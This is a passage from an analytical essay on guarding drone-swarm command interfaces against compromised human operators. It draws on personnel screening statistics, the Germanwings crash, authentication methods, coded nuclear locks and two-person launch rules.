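Two forces can remove the same share of their people even if one is much worse at finding those who are unreliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of one force is unreliable and officials remove all of those people and no one else. The removal rate is 3%. In another force, 10% is unreliable, and officials remove only a fifth of that group, along with about 1.1% of everyone else by mistake. The rate is again about 3%, but most of the unreliable people are still on duty. To find out which case it resembles, a force could investigate a random sample of people its ordinary checks had not flagged and count how many were unreliable.

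Abrams reads too much into the 1990 figure when he concludes that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. Officials removed those 1,900 people over a year, and some of them had a poor attitude or had been convicted of an offense rather than being unstable. The number of unstable people on duty at any one time could have been higher or lower.

What happened around the Bangor submarine base in Washington State is better evidence that screening missed people. About 1,000 of the base's 5,000 servicemen had PRP certification. Between January 1989 and January 1990, three men linked to the base killed seven people, and an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. Two of the killers were fire-control technicians, who help to launch a submarine's nuclear missiles. Abrams reports that all four men held certification and that recent reviews had found nothing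 to justify removing them. (A lawyer for the family of one technician, who also died, disputed the official account that he was a killer.)

Colleagues had seen warning signs in two of these cases. The Marine had talked about killing himself and had pushed a needle and thread through his arms. Navy investigators learned that one technician was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. These cases show that people could pass the reviews while their colleagues knew things that should have ended their certification. None of the four men misused a nuclear weapon, so the cases don't show that the wider safeguards failed.

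Later figures should exist, because the Department of Defense requires every part of the military with such a programme to report its certifications and decertifications by 15 February each year. Similar statistics for swarm operators would be useful from the first year, as long as nobody treated a low removal rate as proof of success.

**Choosing operators in wartime.** By 1991 officials had described the PRP as "a peacetime program" and accepted that following it in wartime might be impractical. Abrams took this to mean that unscreened people might control nuclear weapons in a crisis. The current manual lets the services set up faster screening for people they need for wartime missions.

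This weakness would matter more for swarms. Nuclear crews have spent eighty years preparing for a war that hasn't come, but a force that uses swarms in combat will lose operators and replace them within days. The replacements would get the least checking while using live munitions against a real enemy.

Under the PRP, people whose investigation isn't finished can receive interim certification, but their entry passes must show it, and two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team. A force could similarly limit a wartime operator to a smaller area and fewer weapons until the checks are complete.

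### Ten offenders among ten thousand

Some people hope that a good enough test would pick out future offenders before they reached a command interface. Arithmetic makes this difficult. Suppose a force tests 10,000 people, of whom ten will one day misuse their position. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it flags eight out of ten future offenders. It has a specificity of 95%, which means that it clears 95 out of 100 innocent people. Then:

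- 10 × 0.80 = 8 offenders flagged
- 10 × 0.20 = 2 offenders missed
- 9,990 × 0.05 = about 500 innocent people flagged

Fewer than 2% of the people flagged are offenders, even though the test correctly classifies about 95% of the people who take it. Innocent people are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

In 2003 the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. The council also imagined ten spies among 10,000 employees and assumed a fairly accurate machine. The examiner can set the threshold to catch most spies or to spare most innocent people:

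| Test | Offenders flagged | Offenders missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 8 | 2 | about 500 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Polygraph set to spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests. The council also accepted that fear of a test may deter some people and draw confessions from others. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the FBI, evidently feared the test, but according to Bunn and Sagan he avoided it by not moving to jobs that would have required one.

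A second test is only a partial solution. If the 508 people flagged by the first test took a different one with the same accuracy, about 6 offenders and 25 innocent people would remain. That is few enough to investigate properly, but the two tests together would have missed nearly four of the ten offenders. The calculation also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, when a calm liar might beat both.

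The figures look better if the force only wants to choose operators, not accuse anyone. A force that needs 20 operators can pass over all 508 people flagged and choose from the remaining 9,492. Only two of those are future offenders, so the chance that a random group of 20 contains one falls from about 2% to 0.4%. About 500 blameless people miss an appointment, which is unfair but much less serious than losing a career or going to prison. This advantage comes from needing so few operators, and it would disappear if the force began to treat a failed test as a sign of guilt.

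The rate of ten in 10,000 is also only an assumption. American courts have convicted somewhat more than 200 people of espionage-related crimes since the Second World War, while more than 20 million people have held clearances. That is about one in 100,000, although it leaves out spies who were never caught. At that rate, the test in the first example would flag nearly 5,000 innocent people for each offender tested.

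For a coup, the rate could be wrong in the other direction. These tests screen for rare people with something to hide, but operators who would obey an unlawful order from a popular president may not be rare and may have nothing to hide. They could answer every question about debts, drugs and foreign contacts honestly and still pass.

### Warnings that went nowhere

Checks before an appointment can't find problems that develop later. Pentagon researchers who studied the Americans convicted of spying found that all but one, the intelligence analyst Ana Montes, appear to have joined the government without intending to betray it. The others developed debts, grievances or divided loyalties after they joined. Some said they had treated the five years between reinvestigations as an opportunity.

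Organisations therefore ask supervisors and colleagues to report worrying behaviour. Bunn and Sagan describe how this failed completely in the case of Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. He had defended suicide bombers to his colleagues and supervisors for years. The FBI also had emails between him and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

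Nobody had to be foolish for these warnings to go unheeded. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the army was short of psychiatrists. His positive evaluations would follow him to his next post, but his detailed local files would not. His colleagues knew that he would soon move to Fort Hood, where others would be responsible for him. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Two FBI-led teams, in San Diego and Washington, each thought that the other was watching his emails. The Washington team read his evaluations, found them favourable and decided that he was doing research.

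Peer reporting can fail when the colleagues who should report misconduct are taking part in it. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident while looking into drug use. By the end of the month they had implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, all of whom needed PRP certification for the job.

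Most of these officers could probably have passed honestly. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated perfect scores as the way to promotion, and the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, said the officers had cheated to get 100%. Nine commanders lost their posts and the head of the missile wing resigned. A test meant to measure the officers' skill had made them less reliable, and nobody in this very closely watched group had spoken up about the cheating. A small, elite team of swarm operators could easily develop the same habits, particularly if commanders ranked its members by their scores.

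Supervisors noticed warning signs in the case of Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who began posting secret documents to online friends in 2022. That September a supervisor saw him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop. In October his superiors told him to stop looking into material that his job did not require, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him doing it again. The FBI arrested him in April, and he later received a 15-year sentence. The Air Force's inspector general found that a few people who knew about these incidents had deliberately withheld the details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction.

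That fear is understandable. If a report can end a young man's career, a supervisor who thinks the man is just curious will prefer to talk to him rather than report him. A force would probably hear about more small problems if the usual response were also small, such as a week without access while somebody checked the logs.

All of these cases look easier in hindsight than they were. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of people who sabotaged their employers' computers, in which 97% had already worried a supervisor or colleague. But almost every workplace has someone who complains, drinks or behaves oddly, and very few of these people ever attack anything. A report of worrying behavior is therefore a good reason to talk to the person and check, but it is very rarely enough to support a conclusion about them.

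Swarm operators would at least leave more evidence than missile crews do. A launch officer can serve for years without receiving a real launch order, so an official has to judge reliability from bank statements and behaviour at work. An operator who gives dozens of orders a night leaves a record of actual decisions. A reviewer could see that one operator keeps extending searches beyond the district or approves every target within a second. Someone still has to read the record, and the operator should not be able to edit it.

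### What continuous vetting adds

The United States has tried to close the five-year gap with continuous vetting. Government computers check clearance holders against criminal, terrorism, financial and public records throughout their appointment. When something turns up, an analyst confirms that the record belongs to the right person and decides whether it needs investigation. The Pentagon announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled everyone who held one of its clearances.

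In 2026 the PRP combines the older system of periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. The Department of Defense manual still requires a reinvestigation every five years, while the Department of the Air Force tells supervisors to report information relevant to continuous vetting as well as to PRP certification.

Continuous vetting should be good at finding an arrest for drunk driving or a sudden bankruptcy. Neither Hasan's opinions nor the cheating at Malmstrom would have appeared in police or financial records. Teixeira started posting documents after the Pentagon had finished enrolling people in continuous vetting, and the incidents his supervisors saw weren't reported outside his unit. Because the system relies on existing records, it can't replace colleagues who are willing to report concerns.

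Financial and criminal records would also be a poor guide to a political plot, since officers who joined a coup might have excellent credit. Adding officers' opinions, messages and friendships to the system would produce more relevant information, but it would also let a government find and remove the officers least likely to obey an unlawful order. A democracy should be very reluctant to collect such information about its operators, even though vetting without it will miss some real plotters.

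### People who hide illness

One objection to heavy monitoring is that it teaches people to hide their problems. A missile officer who gets treatment for depression must tell a supervisor, and the certifying official may then take the officer off duty. An officer who says nothing and goes without help stays on duty. Monitoring could therefore increase illness in the force even as reports of it fall.

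There is good evidence that people hide health problems to protect their careers. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots for a 2022 study, and 56% said they had avoided medical care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate. About 27% said they had withheld or misrepresented something on a health questionnaire. The pilots volunteered for the survey, so those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, who had hidden his illness from the airline, deliberately crashed the plane, killing everyone on board.

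Soldiers behave in much the same way. Christopher Warner and colleagues compared the army's routine health screening of a brigade returning from Iraq with an anonymous survey of soldiers from the same brigade. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey. Screening that depends on honest answers evidently gets far fewer of them when the answers have consequences.

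People may fear worse consequences than they would face. In 2022 the agency that handles US clearances estimated that about 5 in 100,000 people are denied a clearance or lose one solely for psychological reasons. But a PRP post is easier to lose than a clearance, and about a quarter of the decertifications in 1990 were for psychiatric or behavioural problems. The Department of the Air Force says that removal is not a punishment and doesn't necessarily make a person unsuitable for other work, but officers may doubt this if their permanent record shows a decertification.

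The objection is strongest against rules that rely on people to report themselves. It is weaker against drug tests or checks of arrest records, which don't require the person's cooperation. Abandoning medical checks would be a mistake, because an exhausted or psychotic operator can do a great deal of harm in one night. It makes more sense to reduce what operators lose by being honest about their problems.

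The PRP already has one rule of this kind. A service member who has been sexually assaulted can report it confidentially to the medical authority, who may tell the certifying official, without revealing why, that the person should come off duty. The same arrangement could cover depression, grief or a new prescription. The operator would leave the command interface for a few weeks on full pay, and the commander would learn only that the operator was unavailable. Privacy could not be complete, because the doctor would need authority to disclose more if the operator seemed dangerous.

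This also requires spare operators. If only two people in a unit can run its swarm, one who takes a month off leaves the other to work every night. Orchestrators are attractive because they save personnel, but having so few operators would give a sick one another reason to say nothing. A force that wants honest reports should train more operators than it needs on any one night, even though it must vet each extra one.

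## How an operator can be compromised and what access control can limit

Vetting makes a dangerous operator less likely, but an operator who passed every check last year can still become dangerous overnight. The remaining safeguards are then authentication and limits on what the operator may order. How much each helps depends on how the operator has been compromised.

### Five kinds of compromise

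Many insiders do damage without meaning to, so a compromised operator need not be a traitor. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) counts unintentional harm as an insider threat alongside sabotage and theft. It draws on more than 3,000 incidents that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have collected. Those cases all ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of compromise is. For a command interface, five kinds are worth separating because they call for different safeguards.

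A malicious operator intends harm. Bunn and Sagan recount the 2011 killing of Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan official and the president's brother, by his chief bodyguard, who had worked with the family for seven years.

An operator can be forced to act by threats. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves forced both to help and left with £26 million. Even after a long investigation, people disagreed about whether one of the managers was a criminal or a victim. Prosecutors charged him with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.

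An impaired operator is ill, drunk or exhausted. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries.

A deceived operator is loyal and alert but acts on false information, which need not come from an enemy. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan used a GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed the receiver's battery. When the receiver restarted, it displayed its own position. He passed those coordinates to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies.

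Impersonation means someone else is using the operator's access, perhaps with a stolen card or at a console a soldier left logged in.

| Kind | Vetting | Authentication | Limits on authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Helps if there is something to find beforehand | No help, because the operator is genuine | Reduce the damage |
| Coercion | Little help, since almost anyone has someone to protect | Little help, apart from a code that secretly signals distress | Reduce the damage, and the reward for kidnapping |
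| Impairment | Can find a long illness, but not one sleepless night | No help, unless the login includes a test of alertness | Reduce the damage, and can end a shift on time |
| Deception | Little help, because honest people believe false reports | Helps if it covers incoming orders and data | Reduce the damage |
| Impersonation | No help against an outsider | The main defence | Reduce the damage if the login fails |

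A distress code is a second code that appears to work normally but alerts headquarters. Burglar alarms often have one. A captain whose children have been kidnapped would take a serious risk by using it, since the kidnappers may know that such codes exist.

Limiting an operator's authority is the only safeguard that helps against every kind of compromise. It works without anyone having to identify the kind of compromise, which outside observers often can't do until it is too late.

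### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, co-pilot Andreas Lubitz deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, explains what other people knew about him and why nobody could stop him.

The airline group knew that Lubitz had been seriously ill. He became severely depressed in August 2008 and interrupted his training at Lufthansa's flight school that November. Lufthansa's medical centre refused to renew his medical certificate in July 2009. Two weeks later, after his psychiatrist reported that he had recovered, it issued a new one on condition that it would lapse if the depression returned. Doctors at the centre, who all knew his history, renewed the certificate regularly until July 2014, but no psychiatrist took part in those later examinations. His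 instructors rated him above standard, and none of the pilots whom investigators interviewed had worried about his behaviour in flight.

Lubitz fell ill again in December 2014. He told several eye specialists that his sight was failing, but they found no physical cause. In February a doctor referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist. On 10 March the same doctor suspected psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Two days later the doctor wrote a note signing him off work for 19 days, including the day of the crash. Lubitz never gave the note to Germanwings.

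None of these doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities. Under German law, a doctor who broke a patient's confidence could go to prison for up to a year. The law made an exception for averting "imminent danger", but did not define the term. BEA thinks the doctors probably assumed the pilot would stay at home. He also had financial reasons to keep quiet. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training, and if he lost his licence, his insurance offered a single payment of about €59,000 but nothing to replace his salary.

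That morning, on the outbound flight to Barcelona, the captain left the cockpit for a few minutes, and Lubitz repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest the aircraft accepts. The aircraft was already descending with permission, so these settings did not change its path, and French controllers' screens did not yet display them.

On the return flight, the captain left the cockpit at 10:30 local time. Half a minute later, Lubitz again set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, and the aircraft began to descend from 38,000 feet. A controller noticed within three minutes and asked the crew what altitude they were cleared for. Civilian controllers called the aircraft eleven times, and French air defence called three times. The captain tried to get back into the cockpit by using the door buzzer and intercom and banging on the door. The aircraft hit the mountain at 10:41, and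 a fighter took off to look for the aircraft seven minutes later.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist bullets and forced entry. To get in, a crew member enters a code on a keypad, which sounds a buzzer, and a pilot inside unlocks the door. In case the pilots are unconscious, an emergency code sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocks the door for five seconds if nobody inside responds. But a pilot inside can cancel the request by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for five minutes, and can repeat this as often as necessary.

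The door therefore lets anyone awake in the cockpit keep others out, even if that person is hostile. In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit on a flight to Seville. The captain entered the emergency code, and the co-pilot recovered enough to open the door before the countdown ended. The same code was no defense against Lubitz, who was conscious and could keep the door locked.

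BEA considered several new designs, including fingerprint access for the crew, a key that a pilot could take when leaving, and a door placed behind the toilet so that pilots never had to leave the secure area. It recommended none of them, because each made a hijacking easier or cost more without improving security.

A command interface could have the same flaw if its designer, worried about thieves and hackers, lets the logged-in operator lock everyone else out. A compromised operator could then use that feature against the lawful commander. Removing an operator should not require their cooperation or access to their console.

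Fortune (2015) reported that Lufthansa's chief executive first said he saw no need for a rule against leaving a pilot alone, but the company changed its position within a day. The rule was already standard in the United States, according to DW's *Airlines bring in two-person cockpit rule* (2015). Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2015) recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or taking equivalent measures.

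When one pilot leaves the cockpit, a flight attendant usually comes in. The attendant can open the door, and BEA suggests that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow thinking. But an attendant may not be able to overpower a pilot, and in several earlier cases even a second pilot could not. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his aircraft into the ground with his co-pilot beside him. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the controls forward just before landing while his co-pilot pulled back, and 24 people died.

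The rule was unpopular with pilots. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) describes 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. EASA counted only a sample of the pilots' answers to reduce their weight, and 165 of the remaining 268 respondents still judged the recommendation ineffective or inappropriate, while 81 supported it. Critics said the rule created security risks, distracted pilots and added to the cabin crew's work. EASA cautioned that the respondents might not represent the industry.

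In July 2016 EASA let each airline assess its own risks and decide whether to require two people in the cockpit, as Flight Safety Foundation explains. German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. Their association said the rule did not increase security and created other risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported one objection, that the door now opened often and at predictable times, which could help a hijacker waiting outside.

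EASA reversed its position again in May 2026. Its bulletin *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* restores the recommendation but lets airlines use other measures if they can show that these are equally safe. EASA says experience in the United States, China, Japan and parts of Europe indicates that the rule has not created risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. The bulletin puts more weight on illness than the original recommendation did, and its stated aim is to prevent loss of control if a pilot becomes incapacitated while alone in the cockpit.

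That is a better-supported reason, because a flight attendant can more easily help with an unconscious pilot than stop one determined to crash. Deliberate crashes are so rare that a decade of statistics could hardly show whether the rule prevents them. A force that uses swarms will have the same difficulty with malicious operators, and would learn more from staged exercises than from waiting for enough real cases.

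### Checking who is at the command interface

Lubitz would have passed any identity check. Authentication is still necessary, because without it anyone who finds a headset can command the force.

A login usually combines something the operator has, something the operator knows and something about the operator's body. A military identity card, for example, contains a chip with a secret key that never leaves it. After the operator enters a PIN, the console sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the console checks the signature. Because the number changes every time, an attacker can't log in by replaying a recording of an earlier login.

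A physical token like this is much stronger than a code the operator reads and types in. In a year-long study that Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attempts to take over accounts. No user who relied only on physical security keys lost an account this way. But these attackers worked over the internet. An enemy on a battlefield may take the card from a dead operator's pocket, which is why the PIN matters.

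Fingerprint and face readers sometimes accept the wrong person and sometimes reject the right one, with the same trade-off between the two errors as in a polygraph test. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2014 that the best fingerprint programs it tested missed the right person in 1.9% of database searches with one index finger and 0.27% with two. NIST's 2025 guidelines for logins require that a reader accept a stranger no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and recommend that it reject the right person less than 5% of the time.

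If a fingerprint reader accepts a stranger once in 10,000 attempts, a thief who gets five attempts has about one chance in 2,000 of being accepted. A legitimate operator who fails 5% of the time would fail twice in a row in one of every 400 logins if the failures were unrelated. Failures are usually related, since a cut finger or a wet glove will spoil both attempts. The one-in-10,000 figure also applies only to a stranger who presses their own finger to the reader, not to one who uses a copy of the operator's fingerprint.

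A login establishes who was at the console when the shift started. The console could keep checking that the same person is there, for instance by measuring the rhythm of their typing. Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion tested typing rhythm in 2009 with 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times. When the best of 14 methods was set so that its two error rates were equal, it rejected the real user 9.6% of the time and accepted an impostor 9.6% of the time.

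A console that checked once a minute at that error rate would wrongly lock out its operator about 46 times in an eight-hour shift. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce false lockouts to less than one every two shifts and still catch about 74% of impostors within three minutes. These calculations assume that each check is independent, but a tired or frightened operator may type differently throughout a shift. That change could be a useful warning of impairment, but locking the console during a battle would be a dangerous response.

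A cheaper method is a short-range radio tag on the operator's vest, which locks the console when the operator walks away. This stops someone else from using an unattended headset, the simplest case of impersonation. It fails if an attacker captures the operator and the console together.

### Forged voices

Cheap software that copies voices has made it unsafe to use an operator's voice as a login. The method is tempting because soldiers have always recognised one another partly by voice, and the interface may already take spoken orders. In 2023 a Guardian Australia journalist made a synthetic copy of his own voice from four minutes of recordings and used it, with his customer number, to get past the voice check on a government benefits line.

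People don't reliably detect synthetic speech either. In a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech and recognised the synthetic clips 73% of the time. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the same person as the original about 80% of the time. Both studies used ordinary listeners and short clips. An officer who knows the general well might do better, but perhaps not over a poor radio link during an attack.

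Software that detects forged speech works best on forgeries like those it was trained on. In the 2021 ASVspoof contest, the best system had an error rate of about 1% on speech sent over telephone lines, but about 16% on compressed recordings from more varied sources. Forgeries and detectors have both improved since, so neither figure describes today's systems, but the gap suggests that a detector that does well in the laboratory may do worse in the field.

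An attacker could use a forged voice to impersonate the operator to a command interface, though requiring a card and PIN would prevent this. The attacker could also impersonate a general to a genuine operator, who would then log in properly and carry out a false order. Senior officers' voices are the easiest to copy because hours of their speeches are public. The Washington Post reported that in 2025 somebody posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent AI-generated messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

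The published advice is to verify a caller's identity through another channel. In 2025 the FBI told officials to call back on a number they had verified themselves, and suggested that families agree on a secret word. Armed forces use an older method, radio authentication tables. One station reads out a pair of letters, and the other must answer with the letter its copy of the table gives. A digital signature on the written order verifies the sender faster. Orders can then be discussed by voice without relying on the voice to identify the sender.

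### Limits that remain after login

Security engineers call the guiding principle least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. It is among the 22 practices that Gardner and colleagues recommend. A captain searching one district for one night doesn't need access to the whole city, the whole fleet or explosives.

A headquarters can write the terms of the captain's delegation and a limit on the number of vehicles into a digital permit, then sign it so that any alteration can be detected. If only the captain's console checks the permit, someone who replaces the console escapes every limit. A stolen console is much less useful if each vehicle carries a copy of the permit and refuses orders outside its terms. Administrators who can change the permits remain a danger.

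Vehicles can enforce some limits more easily than others. Enforcing an expiry time takes only a clock. Keeping to a permitted area requires the vehicle to determine its position, which is difficult when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. "No lethal force" is easy to enforce on a vehicle that carries no weapon, but "fire only at drones" depends on software that can distinguish a drone from a helicopter.

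Expiring permits also limit how long a thief can use stolen access. If a permit lasts 12 hours and a thief steals it at a random moment, it will have six hours left on average. A half-hour permit would have 15 minutes left, but the operator would have to renew it 23 times in a 12-hour night. If jamming or a fault blocks 2% of renewals, the chance of at least one failure is about 37%. Six-hour permits need only one renewal, so the chance of failure is 2%.

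Limits on each order can miss harm that accumulates slowly. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 by taking small amounts that fell within the losses the plant expected. A swarm permit therefore also needs a limit on the total number of vehicles sent in a night or a week. Otherwise an operator limited to ten vehicles per order could send ten, wait for them to finish and then send ten more.

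### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known limit of this kind is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. A crew that has the weapon but not the code cannot set it off.

The United States introduced these locks because it had stationed bombs with its allies. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied fighters on alert with American bombs attached. At some bases, the main obstacle to an unauthorised take-off was one young American sentry with a rifle. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The early locks used short numerical codes. Later ones had longer codes and disabled themselves after too many wrong guesses, so a thief could not try every combination.

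Military officers objected that the code might never arrive. An enemy could disarm the force by killing the people who held the code or cutting their communications. Officers also worried that a lock could jam, and they resented the suggestion that they needed to be locked out. Britain's Royal Navy argued that it was insulting to imply that its senior officers might defy orders, and British missile submarines still have no such locks. American submarines did not require an outside code until the late 1990s, largely because submerged boats are hard to reach.

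Officers may have defeated a similar safeguard because they feared being unable to fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, so that crews would never be without them. The Air Force denied this in 2014. Whoever is right, soldiers under fire would have an even stronger motive to get around a PIN, for example by writing it on the console.

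There is no public record of a permissive action link preventing a lawful use of a weapon, but nobody has tried to use a locked weapon in a nuclear war, so the officers' main objection remains untested. The same kind of lock would suit stored munitions, because a headquarters could keep them locked and release the codes for ten vehicles for one night. A captured truckload of drones would then be much less dangerous. But a traditional permissive action link does not restrict where a weapon goes once it is unlocked, so it would do less to limit a captain who chooses a swarm's targets all night.

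### A simple bound on harm

It is possible to calculate the most that a compromised operator could do before somebody intervenes. Let N be the number of machines the operator controls, r the greatest number of harmful acts each can carry out per minute, T the number of minutes until someone stops them, and m the number of munitions each carries. The number of harmful acts cannot exceed the smaller of two figures:

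N × r × T and N × m

Time limits the number of acts to N × r × T, and ammunition limits it to N × m. The bound is the smaller of the two. Suppose an operator controls 100 machines (N), each with one munition (m) and able to attack once every two minutes (r = 0.5 per minute), and someone stops the attack after a minute and a half (T = 1.5). The time limit is 100 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 and the ammunition limit is 100, so the bound is 75 acts. If the operator could control only ten machines, the bound would be 7.5.

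| Machines | Minutes until stopped | N × r × T | N × m | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, the machines run out of munitions after two minutes, so reducing the stopping time from five minutes to three would not lower the bound. Reducing it from 90 seconds to 30 would lower the bound from 75 to 25. A force that can't stop its vehicles within two minutes should focus on limiting how many vehicles and munitions each operator gets.

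The bound is on the number of acts, not deaths, and one munition in a crowded market could kill dozens of people. It is a worst case, since a real swarm would spend time flying between targets and some attacks would miss. It also covers only weapons, but unarmed vehicles can kill people by blocking every road to a hospital.

### A separate person who can stop the force

The stopping time T includes the time to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, send the signal and wait for the vehicles to respond. We can't rely on a compromised operator to do any of this. The controllers watching the Germanwings flight noticed the descent more than seven minutes before the crash, but all they could do was call the cockpit.

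Rocket ranges have long separated the power to launch from the power to stop a flight. At American ranges, a safety officer who didn't work for the launch company watched each flight on independent instruments and could destroy the rocket over a separate radio link. Many launches now use an automatic system on the rocket instead. In April 2023 such a system fired its charges on SpaceX's first full Starship test flight, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. A military force should therefore measure stopping time up to when the last vehicle has stopped, not when someone presses the button.

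A swarm could have a similar stop officer, whose radio link and picture of the operation don't pass through the operator's console. The stop officer should be able to halt the force but not direct it, which limits what a malicious one could do, though halting at the wrong moment could still get soldiers killed. It also helps if "stop" means something less drastic than destroying the swarm, such as holding fire and flying to an agreed place, because people will use the power sooner if they can reverse the decision.

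A rocket safety officer has an easier job than a stop officer overseeing a swarm would. The safety officer compares the rocket's path with lines drawn before the launch, and crossing a line is reason enough to act. A stop officer watching a swarm search a district would see vans stopping and drones circling, and might not be able to tell an unlawful attack from a lawful one within 90 seconds. Clear limits in the permit would help, since a vehicle outside its permitted area is as easy to spot as a rocket off course.

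### When the link fails or the attack needs the whole force

Jamming may block a stop signal entirely, so T could last as long as the jamming does. Even without an enemy, an operator in the OFFSET exercise had to wait several minutes to issue a recall. Limits stored in the vehicles, including the number of munitions and the time when the permit expires, still work during jamming.

Someone must also decide in advance what a vehicle does when it loses contact. If it returns home, the enemy can stop an attack by jamming the vehicle. If it hovers, it becomes an easy target. If it carries on, nobody can correct a mistake. For the district search, a reasonable compromise would be to keep watching the roads but not fire. A weapon for striking enemy radar sites is built partly to deal with jamming, so the same rule would make it useless.

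A limit of ten vehicles, which reduces a traitor's harm by 90%, can also make an otherwise successful attack fail. Suppose a warship can shoot down 20 drones before any get through, and can reload between attacks. If 100 drones arrive together, 80 reach the ship. If they arrive in ten waves of ten, the ship destroys them all.

A commander who plans such a strike can ask for a higher limit beforehand, because there are usually hours to consider the request. Defence against a surprise attack is harder. If 60 drones approach a base and its operator may launch only ten interceptors, at least 50 drones will get past them, and the rest of the base may have only a minute or two to respond. One answer is to set different limits for different types of force. The operator could then launch every interceptor at once, but use them only in the air above the base. An interceptor with a small warhead and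 a short range would do limited harm if its operator were compromised, even if its software mistook a friendly aircraft for a drone.

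## Requiring two or more people to agree

Limiting an operator to ten vehicles reduces the harm a traitor can do, but some operations need the whole force. For those, a commander could apply the two-person rule, under which the force moves only if a second authorised person agrees. The US Air Force has used this rule in its land-based missile force for more than sixty years and built it into the equipment.

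### How missile crews launch

Two officers share each shift in an underground launch centre. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a Cold War centre in South Dakota that is now a museum. The officers would check that a coded message received over a loudspeaker was genuine. They would then open a small red safe, take one key each, strap themselves into their chairs and read the launch codes aloud to each other before turning their keys at the same moment. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

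A two-officer crew can cast only one "launch vote". Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the current system, that a launch takes votes from two separate crews, four officers in all. The second vote can also come from an aircraft. If one crew tries to block a valid launch, other crews can override it. A single crew can therefore neither start a launch nor prevent one, which serves both halves of the always/never requirement.

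The officers judge whether the order is authentic, but the president alone decides whether it is wise. Wiese writes that the Personnel Reliability Program removes people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The second officer is there to stop a rogue colleague, and the Air Force selects both officers for their willingness to carry out a genuine order.

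A second officer overseeing a swarm would also have to judge whether the order was a good one, which no code can show. The missile force is a good model for the equipment, such as separate keys and a vote from another site, but it provides very little evidence about whether a second person would object to a bad order.

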